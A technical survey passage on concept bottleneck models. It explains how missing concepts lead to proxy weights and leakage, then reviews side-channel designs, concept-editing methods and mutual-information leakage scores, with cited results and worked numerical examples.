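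Poor accuracy doesn't always mean that a concept is missing. Suppose the task is to predict the sex of a crow, and male and female crows look the same. A predictor given the true concepts would be right half the time, but so would a predictor given the whole photograph. Here I(Y;X|C) is zero, and no concept visible in the image would help. In general,

H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that a better list could remove. The second is the noise that remains even when both the image and the listed concepts are known.

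Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, built a test with a known gap in the concept list. The image collection CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and they used only the groups as concepts. Identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes 6.64 bits, and the group provides 4.32 of them. If the image determines the class, the concept list is missing the other 2.32 bits. A predictor given only the group can do no better than guess among five classes, so its accuracy is at most 20%.

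Incompleteness also limits one kind of leakage. The model computes its scores Ĉ from the image, so they can't add more label information to the true concepts than the image does:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C).

If the list is complete, both sides are zero. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes leakage to an insufficient concept list. That explanation is correct under this definition of leakage, but not for leakage between concepts.

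### How one concept stands in for another

Suppose a model must predict A + 2U, where A is a listed concept and U is not. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The encoder predicts A perfectly.

Because of the correlation, U can be split into a part that A predicts and a remainder R that is uncorrelated with A:

U = 0.8A + R.

Substituting this into the target gives

A + 2U = A + 1.6A + 2R = 2.6A + 2R.

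The best linear weight on A alone is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the model also had U, the weights would be 1 on A and 2 on U. Most of A's weight, 1.6 out of 2.6, comes from U, an effect statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

Nothing has leaked, since the score for A contains exactly the information in A. A alone also predicts the target well, accounting for 82% of its variation. But anyone who reads A's weight as its effect will overestimate that effect by a factor of 2.6, and deleting A will also remove most of the model's information about U.

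The weight of 2.6 is right only for data where A and U have the same correlation as in the training data. The table shows the average squared error when a model keeps this weight on data where A and U are related differently.

| Correlation of A and U | Best weight on A | Error with the best weight | Error with a weight of 2.6 | Error when always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 8.20 |
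| 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.36 | 4.00 | 6.60 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 6.56 | 5.00 |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.44 | 11.68 | 1.80 |

When A and U are unrelated, the model does worse than it would by ignoring A and always predicting the average. A model trained on data like that in the last row, with a correlation of −0.8, would learn a negative weight, so its explanation would show A lowering the target when A actually raises it.

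Parisini and colleagues derive a general formula for the best accuracy that listed concepts can achieve, assuming normally distributed concepts and a yes/no label that depends on their weighted sum. Suppose the label is whether A + 2U is positive. The accuracy of a predictor given only A is then

1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(√(usable signal ÷ unpredictable signal)).

| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation −0.8 |
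|---|---|---|
| Signal from A itself | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement or cancellation between A and U | 3.2 | −3.2 |
| Signal from the part of U that A predicts | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Total usable signal | 6.76 | 0.36 |
| Signal from the part of U that A can't predict | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Best accuracy using A alone | 86% | 65% |

A predicts U equally well in both columns, but the accuracy differs because the two effects add up in one and nearly cancel in the other.

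### Concept frustration

An unlisted concept can also disrupt the relation between listed ones, which Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration. In their example, a traveller knows only the distances to the two poles. Those distances are negatively related to each other, and depth, the unlisted concept, is negatively related to both.

The distances to the poles move in opposite directions, even though two quantities that both fall when a third rises usually rise and fall together. Three concepts are frustrated if the product of the signs of their three relations is negative, as it is here because all three relations are negative. On a flat Earth, descending would change neither distance, so there would be no conflict.

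A negative product means that the three quantities can't all be measures of the same underlying scale. It is still logically possible, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another.

The test is hard to apply when nobody has labelled the missing concept. Parisini and colleagues train three models on the activations of an existing network. A CBM provides a direction for each listed concept, and a sparse autoencoder provides candidate directions for unlisted ones. An ordinary classifier shows which directions matter for the task.

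The usual Euclidean angle between two directions gives dimensions that the task ignores as much weight as those it uses. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the task depends only on the first number, they have opposite effects on the answer, and a similarity of −1 would describe them better. The researchers therefore weight each direction by how strongly the ordinary classifier responds to it, averaged over examples near the decision boundary. For each pair of listed concepts, they then look for the candidate direction that conflicts most with the pair.

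The first test was a simulated treasure hunt, in which a model had to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point. Over 50 simulations of each geometry, the weighted score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005). The Euclidean score did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12).

In 600 further simulated datasets, the researchers controlled whether the unlisted concepts reinforced or opposed the correlations among the listed ones. CBMs were less accurate when the unlisted concepts opposed those correlations, while an ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases. The CBMs also predicted the listed concepts less accurately and distorted the correlations among them. The weighted score again detected the frustration, but the Euclidean score did not do so reliably.

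The weighted score from that experiment is harder to interpret. For data generated this way, an ideal classifier would respond to the same direction in the activations everywhere. Every weighted similarity would then be 1 or −1, and the product of three signs could never be negative. The score can rise above zero only because the trained classifier departs from this ideal.

The language experiment used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely correlated, but both tended to rise with sentiment intensity. The vision experiment used photographs of gulls and terns from CUB, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the listed concepts. The missing concept, a solid wing pattern, was more common with white upperparts but less common with a gull-like shape. In both experiments, adding the missing concept to the CBM reduced the weighted score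 for the original pair but did not significantly change the Euclidean score.

This is weak evidence that the method could find an unknown concept. Both reductions had a p-value of 0.049, based on ten overlapping splits of the data. The researchers also chose each missing concept in advance because it formed a frustrated triple. The test would not find every missing concept either, since a concept positively correlated with all the listed ones can matter a great deal without causing any conflict.

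### Adding concepts to the list

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use training to find what the list is missing, then look for words to describe it. Their model, Res-CBM, starts with a list of simple concepts scored by CLIP. It adds a handful of unnamed directions, trained to correct the errors left by the listed concepts. It then replaces these one at a time with new directions, trained to move towards the closest words in a large bank of nouns and adjectives.

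With ten added concepts, Res-CBM reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With 15 added concepts, it reached 67.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.0% for the linear classifier. The gain was largest where the original list was poor. Accuracy on a set of fruit photographs rose from 43.6% to 66.2%. On CUB it rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%, well short of the linear classifier's 72.1%, perhaps because common words don't capture the small differences between bird species.

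These accuracies are not controlled for leakage. The label loss helps shape each new direction, and the nearby word only constrains it, so the concept's score can carry label information that the word doesn't describe. One of the discovered concepts was "nectar", which helped the model distinguish honeybees from dragonflies. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so its score probably reflects flowers around the bee. A method for filling gaps in the list can therefore add another correlated proxy.

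The Mechanistic CBM of De Santis and colleagues takes its concepts from an ordinary network that has already learned the task. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's activations into features, and GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. These names are only guesses, so the researchers have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for each named concept and train a new encoder on those labels. The concept scores come from this encoder rather than from the original features.

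To control for leakage, they limit the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which extends the limit on weights proposed by Srivastava and colleagues. A concept's contribution to a class is the size of its logit multiplied by its weight. NCC is the smallest number of concepts that make up 95% of all contributions, averaged over images and classes. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5. This version of VLG-CBM looks for every concept in every image, not only in images of the class for which GPT-3 listed it.

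| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, all images labelled | 69.1% | 64.6% | n/a |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

The Mechanistic CBM comes within three to seven points of the ordinary network, closer than the other CBMs. De Santis and colleagues did not test Res-CBM, so it's unclear how much of its accuracy Res-CBM would keep under the same limit.

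De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the images. On CUB, the real names gave better accuracy at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the random phrases did about as well from about 10 upwards. Even at low NCC, random phrases did much better than chance, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC doesn't eliminate leakage. With random phrases, the original VLG-CBM came close to the ordinary network's accuracy at an NCC of only 1.5. Its detector could still find a match for the word "bird", and it searched for each phrase only in images of one class.

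The concept labels are another weak point. In a test on CUB, GPT-4.1's labels agreed with the human ones 69% of the time, although the human labels are noisy too. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model lowered accuracy at an NCC of 5 by 15 points on ImageNet but by only about 2 on CUB. The researchers suggest that the smaller drop on CUB may reflect leakage, since its classes take less information to separate.

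### Adding a side channel

Instead of naming the missing information, a developer can let it bypass the concepts through a side channel, also called a residual. In one hybrid design, PCBM-h, a second linear classifier reads the image features directly and corrects the errors of the concept-based one:

class scores = W_f · (W_c · f(x)) + W_r · f(x).

In tests by Shang and colleagues, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.8% to 66.8%.

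Ideally, the side channel would carry only what the list lacks. But good predictions don't require this, as the example with A and U shows. All three of these side channels allow perfect predictions of A + 2U:

| Side channel carries | Weight on A | Weight on the side channel |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 2 |
| A + 2U | 0 | 1 |
| U − 0.8A, the part of U that A doesn't predict | 2.6 | 2 |

In the second row, the model makes its prediction entirely from the side channel. It still displays a correct score for A, but changing that score has no effect on the prediction. Zabounidis and colleagues use the term "concept-residual leakage" for cases where a side channel repeats information from the listed concepts.

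They tested for it by replacing parts of trained models. In one test they gave the label predictor the true concepts, and in another they gave it the concepts predicted for a different image. In a third, they replaced the residual with a random one. A model that depends on its concepts should do much worse with the wrong concepts.

| Dataset and model | Nothing replaced | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
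|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | n/a |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, penalised residual | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB, no residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | n/a |
| CUB, ordinary residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| CUB, penalised residual | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

On CIFAR-100, a residual only needed to identify which of the five classes in a group was correct. The ordinary residual apparently identified the class without using the group, since giving the model the wrong group lowered its accuracy by just one point. The same thing happened on CUB, even though the cleaned-up concept labels already determine the species, so the model needed no residual.

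The CUB results also show that correcting a model's concepts is not enough to test whether it relies on them. Correcting the concepts raised the accuracy of the model with an ordinary residual from 79% to 93%, which suggests that the model relies on its concepts. But it was still 75% accurate when given concepts from the wrong image.

The penalised models had an extra loss that discouraged mutual information between the concepts and the residual. This penalty worked better than two methods that removed only linear correlations. It was less useful with the original CUB labels, where it lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%. Those labels are noisy, which makes it reasonable for a model to rely on the residual.

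The penalty has another drawback, shown in the third row of the example with A and U. Removing everything from the side channel that A can predict brings A's weight back to 2.6. The side channel no longer repeats A, but A is again a proxy for part of U. This problem doesn't appear in CIFAR-100, because a class's position within its group can be independent of the group.

### Corrections that also update the side channel

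Correcting a listed concept usually leaves the side channel unchanged, even when the two are related. If a model underestimates a listed concept A, it has probably also underestimated a related missing concept U. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which correcting a listed concept also updates the side channel.

For each image, the encoder predicts a logit for every concept and every residual variable, along with a covariance matrix that describes how errors in these logits go together. When someone corrects the concepts, the residual logits move from their original mean μᵣ to

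μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ × (corrected concept logits − predicted concept logits),

where Σ꜀꜀ is the covariance among the concepts and Σᵣ꜀ is the covariance between the residual and the concepts. In the example with A and U, suppose the side channel carries U, and the errors in A and U have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Raising A by 1 then raises U by 0.8 and the prediction by 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. This is the same total as before, but now the model attributes only 1 of it to A.

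Training also includes a loss for wrong answers when all the listed concepts are set to their true values. Marcou and colleagues tested the model with shortened concept lists, keeping 22 of the 112 concepts for CUB and 9 of the 85 for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear predictor given true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
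| CBM with hard scores | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM without a residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The residual made up for the missing concepts on both datasets. The AwA2 list is clearly incomplete, since the ordinary network beats the predictor given true concepts by 16 points. On CUB, the predictor given true concepts beats the ordinary network because the cleaned-up labels include features that a photograph may not show. With all 22 concepts corrected, the residual model exceeded 90%, so the residual added useful information even when the model had the true concept values.

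The extra loss seems to matter more than the updating. When the researchers enlarged the residual from 20 to 500 variables and removed that loss, corrections had almost no effect on accuracy, although the model still updated its residual after each one. With the loss, corrections remained effective at both sizes.

Marcou and colleagues measured the response to true corrections but did not report results for random concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues show that a model can pass the test with true corrections and fail the one with random concepts, so the residual may still repeat the listed concepts. Researchers also disagree about whether to allow a side channel, particularly when a model will be used on data unlike its training data.

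### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes three parts that together produce every prediction: about 33,000 known concepts with human-readable names, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learned without labels, and a residual for everything else. Each part contributes to each possible next token's score through a linear layer, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept added.

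In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe an automated pipeline that produced the named concepts by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merging them into a standard list. A model trained on this list then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

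Even with a list this long, the model also uses unnamed activations. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to token scores and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes both the known concepts and the discovered ones, which had no names when the model learned them. In the terms used for smaller CBMs, the discovered concepts are a second side channel, alongside the residual. The 84% therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on the 33,000 concepts that people chose to label.

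The small effect on benchmarks doesn't rule out a large effect on the model's ability to predict text. In a hypothetical four-choice question, removing the residual might lower the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.4 and raise that of each wrong answer to 0.2. The model would still choose correctly, but its loss on that answer would rise from 0.51 to 0.92. Removing the residual from a finished model also differs from training a model without one, where the concepts would have to serve the residual's function from the start and might do so by leaking.

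Madsen and colleagues trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power and found that larger ones relied less on the residual. The larger models also predicted the known concepts more accurately and separated them more cleanly from the unknown part. But a clean separation doesn't guarantee that a named concept's weight reflects only its own effect. In the example with A and U, A had a weight of 2.6 when the side channel was uncorrelated with it.

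## Editing a model when the right concept is not available

The weight of 2.6 on concept A in the previous section does little harm as long as the model only makes predictions on familiar data, but it causes problems when someone tries to change the model. An editor, meaning a person or program that changes a model's behaviour through its concepts, can act only on the model's named concepts. If the right concept is missing, the editor has to give up or use another in its place.

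### Three kinds of edit

An editor can set a concept's score for one input, as the birdwatcher did with the cormorant's beak, but the encoder will probably make the same mistake on the next photograph with glare.

An editor can also delete or reweight a concept for every input. With a linear label predictor, the editor does this by setting the concept's weight to zero or another value, for one class or all classes.

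In models that generate text, an editor can steer the output by raising or lowering a concept's activation as the model writes. In a model like Steerling-8B, raising a concept favours every token it supports. Suppose "legal language" had come to stand in for an unlisted concept, formality. Raising it to make a letter more formal would also make "plaintiff" more likely, and if that word appeared, it would influence the words after it.

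Editing the prompt avoids the need for a fixed list of concepts. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model adds, removes or replaces one concept at a time in another model's prompt. It can use any concept that words can express, and when it replaces "man" with "woman" it also changes "his" to "her". However, these edits change the input but not the model.

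### Why the editor ends up with a proxy

In the earlier example, a model has to predict A + 2U, but only A is a listed concept. Because A and U have a correlation of 0.8, the model gives A a weight of 2.6, of which 1.0 is A's own effect and 1.6 stands in for U.

Suppose an editor wants the model to stop using U, perhaps because U should not affect the decision. The ideal edit would remove U's contribution, 2U, from every prediction. Changing the weight on a listed concept can remove only the part of U that the concept predicts. The share of U's variance in that part is the square of the concept's correlation with U, which is 64% for A and 9% for a concept with a correlation of 0.3. The closest available edit therefore changes the weight on the concept most correlated with U. Here, the best change is to subtract 1.6A, which leaves A with a weight of 1.0.

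The editor cannot find the number 1.6 without data on U, because A's weight doesn't show how much of it is A's own effect. If the concepts are normally distributed, data on A and the target would look exactly the same in a world where A's own effect was 2.6 and everything else was noise. In that world the weight should stay at 2.6.

The simplest remaining option is to delete A. The table gives the average squared difference between the predictions after each edit and the predictions the editor wants. The last column gives the same figures when the weight of 2.6 consists of 2.0 for A's own effect and 0.6 for U.

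| Edit | Weight on A | Own effect 1.0, stand-in 1.6 | Own effect 2.0, stand-in 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| Delete A | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Keep only A's own effect | 1.0 or 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting A removes A's own effect as well as its effect as a stand-in for the missing concept. This is better than doing nothing if the stand-in effect is the larger of the two, but much worse if it is the smaller. The editor cannot tell from the model which case applies.

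Even with the correct weight on A, the predictions are still correlated with U because A is correlated with U. Removing all information about U from the predictions is a different goal from correcting the weight, and when A is the only concept, it requires deleting A.

Setting a score for one input causes a different problem. Suppose the editor can see that U is present there and raises A by 1 to account for it. The output rises by 2.6 instead of 2, and the model's explanation now contains a false statement about A.

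| True A | True U | Correct answer | Prediction before the edit | Prediction after raising A by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the edit cuts the error from 2 to 0.6. In the second, it raises the error from 0.4 to 2.2 because the weight on A already accounted for U's usual presence. An editor who tested the edit only on cases like the first might conclude that it works in general.

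### What happened when people deleted concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested deletion with both known and unknown causes. To build each model, they took an existing network, found a direction in its activations for each concept, and fitted a sparse linear label predictor to the scores along those directions.

The controlled experiment had ten scenarios, each with five classes. In each scenario, the harmful concept was on the list and the researchers knew which one it was. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables contained a cat. Setting the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, and doing the equivalent in the other scenarios, raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Accuracy rose in five scenarios, stayed the same in two and fell in three, even though the editor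 had deleted the right concept.

A second version of the edit worked better, reaching 75.0%. It deleted the concept, then scaled up the class's other positive weights to restore the original total positive weight. Fine-tuning on photographs from the test setting reached 85.9%.

In the crow, cormorant and gull model, the cormorant's score was 2 × wing + 3 × beak − 2. Deleting the beak weight leaves a real cormorant with a score of 0, so the model predicts gull, which scores 1. Rescaling raises the wing weight from 2 to 5, which gives the cormorant a score of 3 and corrects the prediction. But a crow also has black wings, so it now scores 3 as a cormorant and 3 as a crow. Part of the gain from rescaling may therefore come from predicting the edited class more often.

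The user study was closer to real editing. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine scenarios, for a total of 270 edits. For the class with the planted correlation, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and chose which to delete. They did not know what the planted correlation was and saw no accuracy figures until they finished. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

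| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class | With a side channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Same number of concepts, deleted at random | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Concepts chosen by users | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Concepts chosen one at a time using test data | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the test setting | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Each of the 30 participants improved accuracy on average across the scenarios, and eight improved it in every scenario. The comparison with random deletions shows that the choice of concepts mattered. Where beds had appeared with dogs, the edits raised accuracy on beds from 72.0% to 83.0% and accuracy across all five classes from 86.0% to 87.8%, so in that scenario they did not simply favour the affected class.

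It's less clear which concepts the participants deleted. The researchers built the concept list from ConceptNet, using the parts, properties, materials and categories of each class. In all nine scenarios, the harmful object was not one of the five classes. Where keyboards appeared with cats, for instance, the classes were beach, bus, airplane, keyboard and bird. It seems unlikely that any of these put "cat" on the list. Participants may well have removed the cat's influence by deleting a concept like "animal", which could have been listed for "bird". If so, the study shows that deleting proxies can help a good deal, at least when the proxies have no proper role in recognising a keyboard.

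The gains varied in a way that fits this. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7% on keyboards, but only from 42.0% to 45.9% on televisions that had appeared with fireplaces and from 58.0% to 60.7% on paintings that had appeared with lamps. Animal-related concepts look out of place in a list of reasons for "keyboard", but the concepts that stand in for a lamp or a fireplace may be ordinary living-room features that also suit a painting or a television.

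The side channel in the hybrid version kept some of the deleted information. In the controlled experiment, deletion with rescaling gained 5.8 points with the side channel and 9.3 without it. In the user study, the two gains were nearly the same.

### The examples that define a concept

An editor also depends on how the model learned each concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues typically used 50 images with the concept and 50 without, often from a different dataset from the task's. They warn that biases in these images can end up in the concepts. Citing earlier work, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the choice of labelled examples affects the concepts a method extracts.

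The effect on an explanation can be large. Suppose most of the example images of A also showed U, so that the score named "A" measures A and U equally. After rescaling that score to a variance of 1, its best weight is 2.85 and it accounts for 99% of the variation in the target, compared with 2.6 and 82% for the true A. A now seems to explain almost all of the target even though the task is the same, and deleting the score removes more of U than deleting the true A would.

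Schrodi and colleagues avoid choosing concepts in advance. They extract recurring patterns from a network's activations, and on ImageNet their model uses about 21 of 3,000 such patterns per image. The editor therefore has a list based on what the network represents, but someone still has to work out what each pattern means before deciding whether to delete it. They also have a vision-language model, rather than a person, propose changes to the weights.

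### Approximating a retrained model

Deleting a weight leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the model that training would have produced without the deleted concept. Retraining from scratch is slow, so the method uses influence functions, which estimate how far the model's parameters would move if part of the training loss were removed, based on the slope and curvature of the remaining loss. It updates the encoder first, then the label predictor to suit the encoder's new scores. It can also correct individual concept labels or remove training images.

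The table shows the results of deleting one randomly chosen concept from the knee x-ray model and ten from the CUB model. F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms.

| Dataset | F1 after retraining | F1 after the estimated edit | Time to retrain | Time to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays | 0.845 | 0.840 | 259 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| CUB | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

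In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) extend the method to adding training data and report similar results on a fourth dataset, of skin lesions. They suggest using the method to delete concepts that turn out to be spurious or discriminatory.

For that purpose, closeness to a retrained model may be the wrong standard. Suppose a model lists both A and U and has learned the correct weights, 1 and 2. Deleting U without retraining leaves A's weight at 1, which is what an editor who objects to U would want. The predictions then omit U's contribution, and their average squared error is 4. Retraining on the same data lowers the error to 1.44 by raising A's weight to 2.6. This restores the part of U that A predicts, and an accurate estimate of the retrained model will restore it too.

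Scoring random deletions by F1 and running time can't reveal this. If anything, a small loss of F1 suggests that other concepts can supply the missing information. Hu and colleagues found that deleting the ten most influential concepts from the CUB model lowered F1 by only a little over 0.025.

### When another concept takes over

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) directly examines which concepts a model uses after retraining. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds. A model that relies on the background does badly on mismatched combinations, such as a waterbird on land, so the paper reports accuracy on the worst of these groups.

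Six computer science graduate students marked which of a post-hoc CBM's concepts seemed irrelevant to the task. The model typically used 10 to 30 concepts from a much longer list. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 did the marking.

| Model on Waterbirds | Worst group, people choose | Worst group, GPT-3.5 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 38.0% |
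| Deletion and reweighted retraining | 55.6% | 61.9% |
| Full method, CBDebug | 51.9% | 58.3% |

Deletion alone made things worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the model had relied so heavily on backgrounds that it ignored useful concepts, so it had little left to use after the deletion.

Ordinary retraining helped somewhat, but the model replaced the deleted background concepts with other backgrounds. The original model's top five concepts for a waterbird included "harbor" and "lake", and after retraining they included "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". The replacements were already on the full concept list, but the sparse label predictor had not used them while better concepts were available. In a task separating cats from dogs, ordinary retraining left the worst group's accuracy essentially unchanged (84.4%, compared with 84.5% for the original model).

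CBDebug changes the training data to make such replacements less useful. It uses the deleted concepts' scores to estimate how common each combination of background and label is, and gives rare combinations more weight, much as Heidemann and colleagues did with pairs of shapes. It also blends images of the deleted concepts into some photographs that fit the correlation. After this, the top concepts for both classes were all bird features.

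The last result is encouraging, but one of the new features for waterbirds was "orange nape", and the name doesn't show that the score depends on the nape. The accuracy figures also vary a lot across sessions. CBDebug's 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16 points, so the table doesn't show that the simpler reweighting is better than the full method.

More importantly for a model with a missing concept, CBDebug needs the harmful concept's scores. If "water" were not on the concept list, CBDebug would have to use a proxy's scores, such as those for "harbor". It would then give extra weight to waterbirds without a harbour behind them, many of which would still be on open water.

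Two students editing the same post-hoc model agreed on what to delete only 51% of the time on Waterbirds and 45% on cats and dogs. When they edited a different kind of model, which showed them image patches instead of words, they agreed 98% and 82% of the time.

### Gender bias that survives deletion

In principle, a concept list could make a model fairer by leaving out faces, clothing and other signs of gender. Tong, Salaun and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), using 20,792 photographs of people performing 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. They used GPT-3 to list up to 1,976 concepts, most of them objects and places, and CLIP to score them.

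Their measure, bias amplification, starts with how well someone could guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicts. It then subtracts how well they could guess it from the true activity, with random errors added to match the model's performance. Zero would mean that the model's mistakes added no information about gender.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP's image features | 44.1% | 8.7% |
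| CBM | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| CBM using only each image's highest concept scores | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| The same, trained to hide gender | 42.7% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary classifier, trained to hide gender | 42.8% | 7.2% |

The concept layer alone reduced the bias by only half a point. Tong and colleagues then tried deleting the concepts most related to gender. To find them, they trained the CBM to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but the list also included "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". They separately used a language model to select 46 gender-related concepts from their names.

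Deleting concepts and retraining the model did not reduce the bias. Setting the same concepts to zero at test time, without retraining, reduced it by 0.5 points for the top 50 concepts from the gender predictor and by 0.3 points for the 46 from the language model. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. One would expect this difference between the two methods if retraining lets the model use other concepts in place of the deleted ones.

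Tong and colleagues attribute the effect to leakage, which is plausible because CLIP's score for an object can also reflect the person in the picture. But some of the effect may be ordinary correlation, for example if more men than women appeared with footballs. The length of the concept list probably matters too, since removing 46 of nearly 2,000 concepts likely leaves enough for a linear label predictor to recover almost everything in CLIP's image features.

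A list this long is also hard for an editor to inspect. In one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The 25 concepts that contributed most, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but using only those 25 changed the prediction to "cooking".

The most effective method trained the label predictor against a second model that predicted gender from the label predictor's outputs. Combined with the filter on concept scores, it reduced bias amplification by 28% compared with the ordinary classifier. This method requires gender labels for the training images, just as finding the correct weight for A requires data on U.

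### Checks for an editor

These experiments show that people can improve a model by deleting suspicious concepts, and that other concepts can replace the deleted ones after retraining. Neither user study asked participants to correct for a concept they knew was missing. The arithmetic suggests that an editor in this position would choose the most correlated concept, but real editors may go by the concepts' names instead. An editor who uses a proxy can test whether the edit worked.

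**Testing cases where the proxy and the target differ can reveal errors that overall accuracy does not show.** In the tumour example, the model without stage on its list recommends treatment for every high-grade tumour and is right 80% of the time. If a doctor sets grade to "high" whenever a tumour is late-stage, accuracy rises to 90%, but the model still wrongly recommends treatment for every early-stage, high-grade tumour. Reporting results separately for the four combinations of grade and stage would show these errors.

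**Checking every class can reveal unintended effects of an edit.** With a linear label predictor, the editor can calculate these effects in advance by multiplying the change in a concept's score by each class's weight for that concept. In the bird model, suppose someone wants to tell the model that a bird is swimming and uses "hooked beak" because cormorants swim. Raising that score from 0 to 1 adds 3 points to the cormorant, but also adds 3 to the gull and takes 3 from the crow. For a deletion, it is useful to compare the effects with those of deleting the same number of concepts at random, as in the user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

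**An editor can add the missing concept and compare A's weight before and after.** This may not require labels for the whole dataset. Suppose an editor labels U in 100 cases and fits new weights for A and U together. If the target also contains random noise with a variance of 1, the estimate of A's own effect will have a standard error of about 0.17, which is small enough to tell 1.0 from 2.6. If A's weight falls to around 1.0, most of the old weight reflected U's effect, and the editor can now change U directly. If it stays near 2.6, deleting A would have removed a real effect. The labels for U have to come from somewhere other than A, because a detector that predicts U from A would bring back the same confusion.

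## How leakage is detected and measured

Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage, so leakage needs its own tests. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares two CBMs that learned six concepts from 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Both predicted the concepts and the label perfectly. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model still got every label right, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. An editor can also label a missing concept to find out how much of another concept's weight was standing in for it.

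### Scores based on mutual information

The paper turns the concept-by-concept inequalities into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)/H(Y)).

It gives the extra label information in the concept's score as a share of all the uncertainty about the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

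Both run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

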